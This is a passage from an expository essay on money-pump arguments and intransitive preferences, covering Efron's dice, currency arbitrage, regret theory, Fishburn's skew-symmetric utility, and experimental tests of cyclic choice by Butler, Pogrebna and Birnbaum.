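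Bar-Hillel and Margalit do find one remaining weakness, because whoever arranges the races can favour a runner. Suppose two runners meet in a first heat and the winner races the third. If A and C run first, B's chance of winning the final is about 55%, because C will probably come through and B usually beats C. If B runs in the first heat, against either opponent, B's chance of winning both races is 27%. Someone who bets on B before the organiser announces the schedule can therefore lose half her chance of winning. But that is because the organiser controls something she doesn't know about, which makes him more like the used-car seller than the dean.

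### Efron's dice

The bettor on the runners cares only about who wins. A bet on dice can pay either for winning or according to the number rolled, and the same dice can rank differently under the two rules.

The statistician Bradley Efron designed the best-known example, a set of four dice that Martin Gardner described in *Scientific American* in 1970. *Intransitive Dice* (Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to a short 1959 note by Steinhaus and Trybuła, which doesn't mention dice.

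| Die | Faces | Average roll | Beats, two times in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.67 | B |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | C |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.33 | D |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | A |

A beats B whenever A shows a 4, and B beats C whenever C shows a 2. Each happens on four faces out of six, so both chances are 2/3. C beats D whenever C shows a 6, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise C shows a 2 and wins half the time, when D shows a 1, so its chance is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. D beats A whenever D shows a 5, which happens half the time. Otherwise D shows a 1 and wins a third of the time, when A shows a 0, so its chance is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Trybuła proved that the four probabilities in such a cycle cannot all exceed 2/3.

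Suppose a player rolls one die and receives a dollar for each point. If she cares about the average payment, she ranks C first, B and D equal second, and A last. She would pay up to 33 cents to exchange B for C, even though B beats C two times out of three. B wins by only one point (3 to 2), while C wins by three (6 to 3). Which die beats the other depends only on how often each rolls higher, but her average payment also depends on the margin. If an exploiter then offers her B for C because B beats C, she will want at least 33 cents to accept.

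A player who says she prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A because she wants to roll as high a number as possible could have either of two aims. If she wants the highest number on average, she should take C. If she wants a higher number than someone else, she can't choose until she knows which die the other person has.

In the usual game, the opponent picks a die first and the player picks from the rest. She can always choose one that beats the opponent's die two times out of three, so if they bet $1 a roll, she gains 33 cents a roll on average. Her picks form a cycle, as they did in the contest with the three rows of numbers.

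### Does the pump work against people who choose transitively?

Because such picks make money, Poddiakov reverses the money-pump argument. He agrees that intransitive choices lose money when the options have a natural order. But when the options themselves are intransitive, he claims, people with transitive choices are the ones who can be pumped for money. His evidence is a classroom exercise in which G. S. Howard had students bet their own money on intransitive dice. The students assumed that one die must be the best, looked for it, and lost.

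How well a bettor does with a transitive ranking of the dice depends on who chooses the pairs. Suppose a student ranks Efron's dice A, B, C, D and always takes the higher-ranked die in a pair. She is right about A and B, B and C, and C and D, but wrong about A and D. If those four pairs come up equally often, at $1 a roll, she gains an average of 33 cents a roll with three of them and loses an average of 33 cents with the fourth, so she comes out ahead. She would do better if she picked D over A. But an opponent who can choose the pair will offer her A and D every time, and she will lose an average of 33 cents a roll as long as she follows her ranking.

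This loss resembles a money pump in that it is steady and somebody can bring it about at will. It differs in that the bettor has a mistaken belief. She wants to win, and she takes A because she thinks it is more likely to win. If we show her the odds, she will switch to D without any change in what she wants. The professor in the Upfront Money Pump, by contrast, heard the whole schedule of offers before she paid, and she paid anyway.

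Yasgur (2007), in *money pump argument*, doubts that anyone can draw this line. He argues that there seems to be no way to refine a premise of the argument so that it applies to intransitive preferences but not to false beliefs. If people with false beliefs are just as open to exploitation, then exploitation alone can't show what is wrong with someone's preferences. (Yasgur still thinks transitivity, suitably qualified, is a requirement of rationality, but he would defend it in another way.)

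His is a good objection to any version of the argument that relies only on the agent losing money. The definition in *Money-Pump Arguments* avoids the objection, at least for the dice, because it requires the agent to know in advance what decision problem she faces. A student who is wrong about the odds doesn't know this, so her losses don't count as a money pump.

Poddiakov's earlier paper, *Intransitive Character of Superiority Relations and Decision-Making* (2006, under the spelling Poddyakov), supports the same reading. It describes four situations, according to whether a relation is transitive and whether a person thinks it is. Howard's students belong in the one where the relation is intransitive but the person thinks it is transitive. Poddiakov says psychologists have hardly studied this mistake, because they usually give people options that do have an order and then look for intransitive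 choices.

If one die beats a second and the second beats a third, it can be a serious mistake to infer that the first beats the third. Conrey and colleagues checked every set of three six-sided dice whose faces are numbered from 1 to 6, with repeats allowed, and add up to 21, as on an ordinary die. In 4,417 ordered triples, the first die beats the second and the second beats the third. The first also beats the third in only 1,756 of these, or about 40%. The third beats the first in 1,731, and the rest are ties.

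### Can swapping dice make money?

Valsiner and Poddiakov (2013), in *Intransitivity cycles and their transformations*, describe a game in which players can buy dice from each other, with offers such as $5 for a die. They say that it can be profitable to keep buying the next, more advantageous die in the cycle, in which case the money pump benefits the player who chooses intransitively.

Whether a bettor loses money by paying to exchange dice depends on the price. Suppose two players hold neighbouring dice from Efron's set and roll for $12, which the loser pays to the winner. The favourite wins with probability 2/3, so the player holding it gains $12 × (2/3 − 1/3) = $4 on average and the other loses $4. If the player with the weaker die buys an exchange before rolling, her average result goes from −$4 to +$4, so the exchange is worth $8 to her. If she pays $5 for it, she is $3 better off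 on average than if she had kept her die.

But the seller goes from +$4 to −$4, so he should not accept less than $8. If both players know the odds and care only about money, no price leaves both of them better off. The buyer's profit therefore depends on a seller who asks too little, just as the first bettor's depended on a bookmaker who offered even money on a sure winner. She also has to roll the dice between purchases, because buying all the way round the cycle without rolling would mean paying several times and winning nothing.

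So Valsiner and Poddiakov are right that a person can choose intransitively, pay at every step and grow richer, which corrects the view that a circle of choices must lose money. Their point doesn't help the professor, because she rolls no dice between her swaps and has nobody to win money from. Poddiakov also quotes the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who called money-pump reasoning a clever device that "applies transitive thinking to intransitive world". That complaint is fair when someone uses the argument against dice players, but it doesn't apply to the dean's contracts, which don't compete with each other.

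### A game that does look like a pump

A version of rock-paper-scissors made up for this report comes much closer to a money pump. Both players show their shapes openly, and when play stops, whoever has the losing shape pays the other $1. The opponent can change shape for free, but each change costs the player 10 cents. She is myopic, so she judges each change as if play were about to stop. She starts with scissors against rock.

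| The opponent shows | She holds | She pays 10 cents for | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Scissors | Paper | $0.10 |
| Scissors | Paper | Rock | $0.20 |
| Paper | Rock | Scissors | $0.30 |
| Rock | Scissors | | |

After three payments she again has scissors against rock, and she is 30 cents poorer. She won nothing along the way, and she made no mistake about which shape beats which. *Money pumping*, a post about the axioms of expected utility, uses a looser description, in which a money pump is any circle of acceptable trades that leaves the agent poorer. By that description, the opponent has pumped her.

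Yet she has no cyclic preferences. She prefers winning to losing and more money to less, and each time she paid 10 cents to turn a loss of $1 into a gain of $1. If play had stopped after any of these payments, she would have been right to make it.

Myopia alone wouldn't have made her lose money to the dean. If her preferences among the three contracts had formed an ordinary ranking, the values would have cancelled, as they did for the bets on the runners, and he could never have brought her back to where she started with less money, even if she never looked ahead. But the values cancel only if each contract is worth as much to her when she trades it away as when she got it. In the game, her paper is worth $1 to her when she buys it, and then the opponent's free move to scissors makes it worth −$1. She gains $2 from each purchase and loses $2 from each of the opponent's replies, so her net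 loss is the fees.

She only needs to know the rules to stop paying. If the opponent always has the last move, she will lose the dollar whatever she does, so she should keep scissors and save the 30 cents. If she has the last move, she should wait for it, pay 10 cents once and finish 90 cents ahead. She doesn't have to change what she wants in either case. The professor, by contrast, paid in the Upfront Money Pump because of her foresight.

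She might pay three times even if she foresees every reply. Suppose that after each of her decisions there is a probability h that play stops before the opponent can reply. Paying then gives her a probability h of winning a dollar instead of losing one, which is worth 2h dollars. If play continues, the opponent replies and she is behind again, just as if she had refused. She should therefore pay whenever 2h is more than the $0.10 she pays, or h is above 5%. Someone who saw her pay three times and end up behind couldn't tell whether she had been myopic or unlucky.

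An organiser who could rearrange the race after every payment could do the same to a myopic bettor on the three runners. Suppose she holds the best bet, which is on C against A. He replaces A with B, which cuts her chance to 0.40, and charges her up to $20 to switch to B. He then replaces C with A and charges her up to $10 to switch to A. Finally, he replaces B with C and charges her up to $30 to switch to C, which returns her to her original bet. She has paid him nearly $60, and he can start again.

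### Why a cycle of exchange rates pays

The exploiters so far have needed a mispriced bet, a mistaken opponent, or a myopic one whose position they could spoil for free. Currency traders can make money from a cycle without any of these, through what economists call arbitrage. Suppose one crown buys 1.1 florins, one florin buys 1.1 ducats, and one ducat buys 1.1 crowns. A trader who starts with 1 crown can exchange it for 1.1 florins, then 1.21 ducats, then 1.331 crowns. She gains 0.331 crowns and can repeat the circuit if the rates stay the same.

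It works because each link in the cycle is a trade that somebody has promised to make. If a single dealer posts all three rates and honours them, he ends each circuit with the same florins and ducats as before and 0.331 crowns fewer. The dealer is in the professor's position, because he has agreed to three trades that together only lose him money. The trader just wants more crowns. If three dealers post one rate each, she makes the same profit, but no dealer need have inconsistent prices, since they may just disagree about what the currencies are worth.

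Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, treat exchange rates and rankings with the same mathematics. They take the logarithm of each rate, so that multiplying rates along a route becomes adding logarithms. If X(i, j) is the logarithm of the number of units of j that one unit of i buys, then no one can profit from the three currencies exactly when

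X(i, j) + X(j, k) + X(k, i) = 0

They call this sum the curl, a term from the mathematics of flowing liquids, where it measures how much a current swirls. For the crowns, florins and ducats it is 3 × log 1.1, or about 0.29. The curl is zero whenever each currency has a single price and each rate is the ratio of two prices, because the logarithms of the prices then cancel around the loop. The same cancellation protected the bettor when she swapped one bet for another.

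For the curl to be zero, the order must have no cycles and the sizes of the differences must also be consistent. Suppose a crown buys 1.1 florins or 1.3 ducats, a florin buys 1.1 ducats, and these rates also hold in reverse. The order is transitive, since a crown is worth more than a florin, a florin more than a ducat, and a crown more than a ducat. But a trader can exchange a crown for 1.3 ducats, the ducats for florins, and the florins for about 1.07 crowns.

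Jiang and colleagues tested the condition on seven currencies, using rates from Yahoo's currency converter on 6 November 2007. One US dollar bought 114.67 yen, whether exchanged directly or through the euro (0.6869 × 166.9365). They found no profit in any loop of three currencies, and since every pair could be exchanged directly, this ruled out profit from longer loops too. If some pairs don't trade directly, a longer loop can be profitable even when no loop of three is. A converter that calculates every rate from one list of prices would give the same result, so the test illustrates the mathematics better than it shows how real dealers behave.

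The method can also describe a contest. Each pair of runners has a margin, which is the favourite's chance of winning minus its chance of losing. The margins are 0.10 for A over B, 0.20 for B over C and 0.30 for C over A, and the curl is their sum, 0.60. Jiang and colleagues split such margins into two parts. One comes from giving each competitor a score, with the scores chosen to fit the margins as closely as possible, and the other is a purely cyclic remainder.

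| Link | Margin | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| B over C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C over A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

B and C have equal scores and A's is slightly worse, but a cyclic advantage of 0.20 on each link makes A the favourite against B. In rock-paper-scissors, where every margin is 1, the scores are all equal, so the margins come entirely from the cyclic part.

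With a $100 prize, the runners' curl of 0.60 corresponds to $60, the limit of what the organiser could charge the myopic bettor for one circuit, because changing sides in a race is worth exactly the margin to her. But he could collect it only because he was free to rearrange the race after each payment and she didn't see it coming. The currency trader needs neither advantage, since the dealer has to honour a posted rate, but nobody has to exchange a bet on A for a bet on C, or the reverse, just because C usually beats A.

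Jiang and colleagues call the cyclic part an "inconsistency" in every case, although they stress that it need not come from error or noise and may be a property of the thing measured. A dealer can remove such an inconsistency from his rates by correcting a price, but nobody can correct the runners' margins, because they depend on how fast three people run.

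## Can a cycle among options become a cycle in one agent's preferences?

The bettors and dice players wanted to win, and they used the cycle among the teams or dice only to decide what to back. But a person can also count one option as better than another because it would probably beat it, even if she has no opponent and nobody will pay her for winning. When the options form a cycle, her preferences form one too.

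### The probable-winner rule

Butler and Blavatskyy (2019) argue in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* that intransitive choices can be justified. Butler and Pogrebna's *Predictably intransitive preferences* repeats an example from Butler and Blavatskyy, which has three investment portfolios with independent results.

| Portfolio | What it pays | Average | Probably does better than |
|---|---|---|---|
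| **A** | $4m with probability 2/3, otherwise $1m | $3m | B (probability 2/3) |
| **B** | $3m for certain | $3m | C (probability 2/3) |
| **C** | $5m with probability 1/3, otherwise $2m | $3m | A (probability 5/9) |

A does better than B whenever A pays $4m, and B does better than C whenever C pays $2m. C does better than A if C pays $5m (probability 1/3) or if both pay their lower amounts (probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9), so C does better than A with probability 5/9.

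Under the probable-winner rule, a person should prefer whichever of two options is more likely to turn out better. For the portfolios, this means preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Butler and Pogrebna call this the Steinhaus-Trybuła paradox, after the two mathematicians whose 1959 note underlies Efron's dice. Steinhaus and Trybuła applied the idea to steel bars picked at random. A bar of type A can be more likely than not to be stronger than one of type B, and the same can hold for B over C and C over A.

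The paradox has a limit. Suppose A pays its higher amount with probability p and C pays its lower amount with the same probability. A then beats B, and B beats C, with probability p. C loses to A only if A pays its higher amount and C its lower one, so C beats A with probability 1 − p². When p is 2/3 this is 5/9, as in the table. The weakest link is strongest when all three are equal:

p = 1 − p², so p = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618

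Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, report that in any cycle of three independent lotteries, at least one lottery beats the next with a probability of 61.8% or less.

Butler and Blavatskyy compare the paradox to a voting paradox in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, although each voter has an ordinary ranking. In the example, nine equally likely combinations of results for A and C correspond to the voters.

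| Results | Combinations out of 9 | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| A pays $4m, C pays $2m | 4 | A, B, C |
| A pays $4m, C pays $5m | 2 | C, A, B |
| A pays $1m, C pays $2m | 2 | B, C, A |
| A pays $1m, C pays $5m | 1 | C, B, A |

A finishes above B in six combinations, B above C in six, and C above A in five. The investor always knows how she would rank the results if she could see them. The cycle appears when she counts the combinations in which one portfolio finishes above another.

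### The broker and the investor

In Butler and Blavatskyy's story, a fund manager rewards a broker for selecting a portfolio that outperforms the others. If the manager offers two portfolios at a time, the broker should pick A over B, B over C and C over A. His picks then form a cycle but his preferences don't, as with the player who chose among the three rows of numbers.

Now suppose an investor will own whichever portfolio she picks and will never hear how the others did. If she still follows the probable-winner rule, she strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A at the same time. She is ranking what she will end up with, since a portfolio she rejects has no further effect on her. Her preferences are cyclic in the same way as the professor's.

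She is also vulnerable to the Upfront Money Pump. Suppose she holds A. If she refuses to pay a fee to keep it, she will end up with B, as the professor would have, so her first choice is between B and A minus the fee. With a fee of $999,999, A still pays $3,000,001 with probability 2/3, which beats B's $3m, so she pays almost a million dollars to keep a portfolio she already owned.

The fee can be this large because the probable-winner rule gives no weight to the size of a win. Under this rule, a person would give up a certain $3,000,000 for a 51% chance of $3,000,001 and a 49% chance of nothing. An investor who ranked the portfolios by their average payment would be indifferent among them and would not pay any fee.

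With more than two options, the rule also has the odd result that removing an option she did not choose can change her choice. If all three portfolios are available and she wants the one most likely to be the best, she should take A, which comes first in four of the nine combinations, against three for C and two for B. If somebody then withdraws B, she should switch to C, because C probably does better than A.

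The statistician Blyth discussed paradoxes of this kind in 1972, and another statistician, Pratt, commented on his paper. Butler and Pogrebna cite Pratt for the view that such preferences are unreasonable, so we should give up the rule and keep transitivity. They side with Blyth because businesses do reward people for outperforming others, and because no theory that assumes transitivity comes with a warning that it fails for people with such preferences.

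Their first reason supports only the broker. Bar-Hillel and Margalit's defence of intransitive choices in contests also applies to him, but not to the investor, who isn't in a contest. If she follows the rule anyway, Pratt's view of it seems right.

### Regret

Regret can give someone a better reason for comparing options. In regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1982, a person choosing between two gambles considers how she would feel if the one she rejected turned out to pay more. The three gambles below pay according to the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with equal numbers of red, white and blue balls.

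| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| **Q** | $200 | $300 | $100 |
| **R** | $300 | $100 | $200 |

Each gamble gives equal chances of $100, $200 and $300, so someone who cares only about her winnings should be indifferent among them. But Q pays $100 more than P on red and on white, and $200 less on blue. R has the same advantage over Q, and P over R, but on different pairs of colours. Under the probable-winner rule, she would prefer Q to P, R to Q and P to R.

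If large regrets hurt more than in proportion to their size, the cycle runs the other way. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, describes a formula that covers both cases. For each colour, the agent takes the difference between the two payments, raises its size to a power β, and counts the result for or against the gamble. With value measured in dollars, Q's total against P is

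100^β + 100^β − 200^β = 100^β × (2 − 2^β)

When β is 1, the total is zero and she is indifferent, as expected utility theory requires of someone who values each dollar equally. When β is below 1, two small advantages outweigh one large one, and as β approaches zero only the number of wins matters, which is the probable-winner rule. When β is above 1, the possible loss of $200 outweighs the two small advantages, so she prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P.

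The professor's preferences among the contracts fit the same pattern. Suppose she scores a salary gap by squaring the number of $500 steps in it, and scores each step in rank as 1.5. One step in rank (1.5) outweighs $500 (1), so she prefers A to B and B to C. But $1,000 (4) outweighs two steps in rank (3), so she prefers C to A. Her standard is comparative because the weight she gives to a salary depends on the other salary in the comparison.

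Whether an exploiter can pump the regretful gambler depends on what she would regret. Suppose β is 2, she holds P, and the exploiter uses the upfront scheme with a fee of $20. If she compares only the two gambles she is really choosing between at each decision, she expects to choose R over P at the end and Q over R before that, so she pays $20 at the start to avoid Q. But all three gambles were available to her, and she may regret missing any payment she could have had. Each gamble then exposes her to the same regrets, attached to different colours, so she has no reason to avoid Q and does not pay the $20.

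### One matrix, two readings

Peter Fishburn and others developed a more general theory, skew-symmetric bilinear utility, which allows cyclic preferences without referring to winning or regret. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) sets out its mathematics. Expected utility theory gives a number to each outcome, but Fishburn's theory gives a number v(x, y) to each *pair* of outcomes, which we can read as how strongly the agent prefers x to y. The number is positive if she prefers x, negative if she prefers y, and zero if she is indifferent. Swapping the outcomes reverses the sign, so v(x, y) = −v(y, x), which is what "skew-symmetric" means.

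To compare two lotteries, L₁ and L₂, the agent averages over every pair of outcomes they might produce:

V(L₁, L₂) = Σ Σ L₁(x) × L₂(y) × v(x, y)

Here L₁(x) is the probability that the first lottery gives x, and L₂(y) the probability that the second gives y. She likes L₁ at least as well as L₂ exactly when V is zero or more. If v(x, y) is always the difference between two utilities, u(x) − u(y), the formula reduces to a comparison of expected utilities and cycles are impossible. Otherwise they can occur, as they do if we give the professor these numbers:

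| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| **C** | +1 | −1 | 0 |

This is the payoff table for rock-paper-scissors, with A as rock, B as scissors and C as paper. In the game, it shows what the row player wins from the column player, and neither player needs cyclic preferences to play. Applied to the professor, it shows one person's preferences among three contracts, and those preferences are cyclic.

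In the game, a player can choose a mixed strategy, which means picking her move at random with fixed probabilities. If she makes each move one third of the time, her average payoff is zero whatever her opponent does, so nobody can gain from her on average. For the professor, the corresponding choice is a fair draw among the three contracts. Call it M. Compared with contract A, its value is

V(M, A) = ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−1) + ⅓ × (+1) = 0

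The result is the same for B and C, so she doesn't prefer any of the contracts, or any lottery over them, to M. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that every finite skew-symmetric table like this one has at least one unbeaten mixture.

An old objection to cyclic preferences is that someone who has them will be stuck when she has to choose from all three options. She isn't stuck if she can have M. Davidson and colleagues raised the objection by complaining that Mr. S. would always rather have another job than the one he took, and Rubinstein and Segal describe the same worry as "indecisiveness".

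### Does the mixture protect her from pairwise offers?

M protects her only until the draw. If she draws contract A, she will want to exchange it for C, and the dean can start again. But a rock-paper-scissors player whose random choice comes up rock has no reason to pay to switch to paper unless she has learned something about her opponent.

The dean can even make money before the draw if he mixes cash with the contracts. Suppose each dollar of difference between two outcomes adds 0.001 to the strength of the professor's preference for the one with more money. She holds M, and the dean announces four offers. As before, he stops when she accepts one.

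| Offer | What she is really choosing between | Strength of preference | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: exchange M for A plus $1 | A + $1, or M | 0.001 | Accepts |
| 3: exchange M for C | C, or A + $1 | 0.999 | Accepts |
| 2: exchange M for B minus $30 | B − $30, or C | 0.97 | Accepts |
| 1: pay $20 and keep M | M − $20, or B − $30 | 0.01 | Pays |

The table, read from the bottom of the schedule back to its start, shows why she pays $20 to keep a lottery ticket she already had. No lottery over the three contracts alone beats M, but A with an extra dollar does, and small sums of money can create a new cycle that includes M. The even mixture is therefore safe for a player in a game but unsafe for a person with cyclic preferences, even though the same table of numbers describes both. In the game, each mixture has an average payoff against a given opponent, and a fee only reduces that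 average.

### Do people have cyclic preferences?

Butler and Pogrebna used the paradox to design lotteries that might produce cycles in real choices. Their subjects were 100 undergraduates at the University of Warwick. Ten sets of three lotteries followed the new design, and an eleventh served as a control. Each lottery had three equally likely prizes. In the set that produced the most cycles, the lotteries were:

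| Lottery | Prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | £15, £15, £3 | £11 |
| **Y** | £10, £10, £10 | £10 |
| **Z** | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

The students chose from every pair and also ranked all three lotteries in each set. They did everything twice, with another task in between. Each student then drew one question at random and played the lottery they had chosen in that question for real cash.

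In the ten sets, Butler and Pogrebna found cycles in 26.5% of the triples of choices. The rate was 6% in the control and between 18% and 59% in the others. For the lotteries in the table, students chose Y over X 71.5% of the time, Z over Y 64.5% of the time, and X over Z 73% of the time. The probable-winner rule gives the opposite choice in all three pairs. Across the ten sets, cycles that ran opposite to the rule outnumbered cycles that followed it by 19 to 7.

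The average is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles, so random choice would produce a cycle 25% of the time. A better test is whether students repeated their patterns. They did so in 366 of 1,000 cases, compared with the 125 expected from random choice, and 117 of the repeated patterns were cycles. Only 26 of these came from the set in the table, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual set.

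Rubinstein and Segal give another reason for caution. Suppose a person compares two lotteries by imagining one result from each, and imagines new results for every comparison. With the three portfolios, her chance of a cycle is 2/3 × 2/3 × 5/9 = 20/81 in one direction and 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/9 = 4/81 in the other, for a total of 24/81 = 8/27, or about 30%. Rubinstein and Segal prove that no three lotteries can give such a person a higher chance of a cycle. (Butler and Pogrebna apply this figure to people who pick one of several complete rankings at random for each comparison, but Rubinstein and Segal's limit for those people is 1/3.) Only the set in the table clearly exceeded these limits. A person who compares lotteries this way can choose in a circle without having cyclic preferences, because she has no settled preference between any two of them.

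Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, objected to the statistical tests. Suppose one third of a group ranks the options X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y. Two thirds of the group then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X, although no individual has cyclic preferences. Birnbaum's model instead assumes that each person has a true pattern of preferences, which may or may not be a cycle, and sometimes answers by mistake. If someone errs on a question with probability e, her two answers to it will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 18% when e is 10%. Birnbaum could therefore use the repeated questions to estimate the errors and the true patterns separately.

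He found convincing evidence of reverse cycles in three of the eleven sets, where he estimated that 51%, 34% and 38% of the students truly had them. His average estimate across all eleven sets was 18%. He rejected the probable-winner rule as a description of how people choose. In the three sets with the clearest cycles, no student gave the rule's pattern both times.

Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that the reanalysis largely supported the original findings, and accepted that the evidence for "regret" cycles was the stronger. He and Pogrebna had not predicted a direction, because they had combined features that might push people either way. According to Birnbaum's analysis, the formula with β produces the reverse cycle for X, Y and Z only if people match the prizes position by position, as they could with the coloured balls. But the lotteries were independent,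 so £27 from Z wasn't paired with any particular prize from X, and regret explains the cycle only if the students compared prizes as though they were paired.

Birnbaum later repeated four of the sets with 24 students, each of whom faced every choice 60 times over 30 sessions. He excluded two who answered almost at random and found significant evidence of cyclic preferences, at least some of the time, in seven of the other 22. Only one of them fitted the probable-winner rule throughout. Another student switched to a cycle late in the experiment and repeated it without deviation in the last eight sessions. However, the reverse cycle that had seemed to describe half of the Warwick students on X, Y and Z described only about 2% of patterns in this experiment.

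Results from other designs also suggest that true cycles exist but are uncommon. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, measured each subject's tendency to regret, built choices that should have produced cycles in that person, and saw only a few. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to infer preferences, because people make easy choices faster and more reliably than hard ones. Among the loops of options for which they could establish every preference, 19% were truly cyclic in one existing dataset and 14% in another. Many of these cycles came from a series of small trade-offs. For example, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up a large part of that chance for a much bigger prize.

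### Could such preferences be rational?

Paul Anand has argued since the 1980s that rationality doesn't require transitive preferences, and Fishburn took a similar position. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, defends some cycles by arguing that choice is essentially comparative and that the value of a difference needn't grow in proportion to its size. The professor could defend her ranking of the contracts this way. Telling her that she must treat a $1,000 gap as two separate gaps of $500 seems to assume the transitivity she is questioning. Baumann admits that accepting such cycles can lead to hard choices, but denies that it makes rational choice impossible.

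Butler also argues that if someone aims to maximise her chance of earning the larger return, obeying transitivity will sometimes make her choose the worse option. He compares this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leads to a result that both like less. Social scientists don't dismiss that game as a curiosity, even though it is only one of 78 types of simple two-player game. But Butler's argument assumes that what matters is earning more than the rejected option would have paid. The investor who keeps her returns loses nothing on average by choosing A over C, since both pay $3m.

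The case against cyclic preferences is stronger for someone who cares only about what she ends up with. She describes her outcomes herself, in dollars or contracts, so the description isn't in dispute. By that description, she pays for something she could have kept for free, even if she has a lottery to fall back on. Her defenders can still appeal to resolute choice, or say that a loss in such a contrived series of offers is no reason to give up preferences that serve her well elsewhere. If she cares about regret, they can also reply that what she turned down may be part of her outcome, but this removes the cycle from her preferences among outcomes.

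It would help to know whether people stand by their cycles once they notice them. In Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, 33 students chose in the reverse cycle among X, Y and Z in the first round but not the second, while only 13 did so in the second but not the first. Between rounds the students ranked all three lotteries, which Birnbaum suggests may have affected their preferences. In a more direct test, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people whether they endorsed principles of choice and let them revise their choices, but only where they had violated a principle they endorsed. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports an experiment with a modified design, covering transitivity among other principles, and concludes that worries about bias in the earlier experiment were well founded. One worry was that the wording made the principles attractive without mentioning reasons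 to reject them, such as the wish to avoid regret.

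## Does losing to an opponent show that an agent's preferences are incoherent?

A player can lose repeatedly at rock-paper-scissors even if her preferences are coherent. People say that a good player exploits a bad one, just as they say that the dean exploits the professor, but the two cases differ. The dean relies on how the professor ranks three contracts. He knows nothing that she doesn't, and she is sure to lose once she faces his offers. The good player relies on his opponent's habits or mistakes. He has to predict her throws better than she predicts his, and he usually gains only on average.

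### Measuring exploitability

The exploitability of a strategy is how much more than the value of the game an opponent gains, on average, by playing the best reply to it. The value is the average result that a player can guarantee by playing as well as possible. In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero, because both players have the same moves and payoffs.

If a player throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the same three throws are worth s − p, r − s and p − r to her opponent, by the formulas given earlier. An opponent who knows these probabilities chooses the throw with the largest gain, so

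exploitability = the largest of (s − p), (r − s) and (p − r)

| Her strategy | He throws rock | He throws paper | He throws scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rock 50%, paper 25%, scissors 25% | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three gains in each row add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all of them are zero. They are all zero only when r, p and s are equal, so the even mixture is the only strategy that nobody can exploit.

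Against the player in the second row, the opponent throws paper every time. He wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, so at $1 a round he makes an average of 25 cents a round but may well lose the next one. Against the player who always throws rock, he wins every round, so her loss is as certain as the professor's. But this isn't a money pump, because she would change her throw if she knew he was going to throw paper, whereas the professor knew every offer in advance and paid anyway.

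An exploitable strategy isn't always a mistake. Someone who knows that her opponent always throws rock should always throw paper, and that strategy also has an exploitability of 1. The even mixture would be safer, but it would win nothing from him on average.

### Four players

These calculations assume that the player prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing. If her preferences among those three results formed a cycle, payoffs of +1, 0 and −1 couldn't represent them, and we couldn't say how bad a defeat was for her. To find out whether cyclic preferences make someone exploitable in the game, we need a player whose cycle doesn't involve the game's results. Suppose she prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, but has the usual preferences about winning, drawing and losing at rock-paper-scissors.

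| | Plays the even mixture (exploitability 0) | Always throws rock (exploitability 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Transitive preferences** | A player who wants to win and has no idea what her opponent will do | An expected-utility maximiser who wrongly expects scissors |
| **Cyclic preferences** | The fruit lover, choosing each throw by rolling a die | The fruit lover, throwing rock out of habit |

The expected-utility maximiser thinks that her opponent will throw scissors 60% of the time and each of the other shapes 20% of the time. At $1 a round, her expected gain is $0.60 − $0.20 = $0.40 from rock, $0 from scissors and −$0.40 from paper. She throws rock and her opponent throws paper in all of the next hundred rounds, so she loses $100. Her preferences are still coherent, and she chose the best move by her own estimates.

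Someone who started with an open mind would stop expecting scissors after a long run of paper. But expected utility theory doesn't specify an agent's starting beliefs. A player who was certain from the outset that each throw is a fresh draw with a 60% chance of scissors will put any run of paper down to bad luck, which is a serious fault in her beliefs.

Because the fruit lover picks her moves by rolling a die, an opponent who studies her for years will still only break even on average. But a greengrocer who knows her tastes can use the Upfront Money Pump to charge her for keeping an apple she already owns. The greengrocer could not do this to the expected-utility maximiser.

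We can't tell from the score whether a player's preferences form a cycle, because each column of the table contains one player with cyclic preferences and one without, and both get the same results.

### A predictor who profits from an orderly buyer

The expected-utility maximiser had a false belief, but Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe an agent who is exploited for money despite having true beliefs and orderly preferences.

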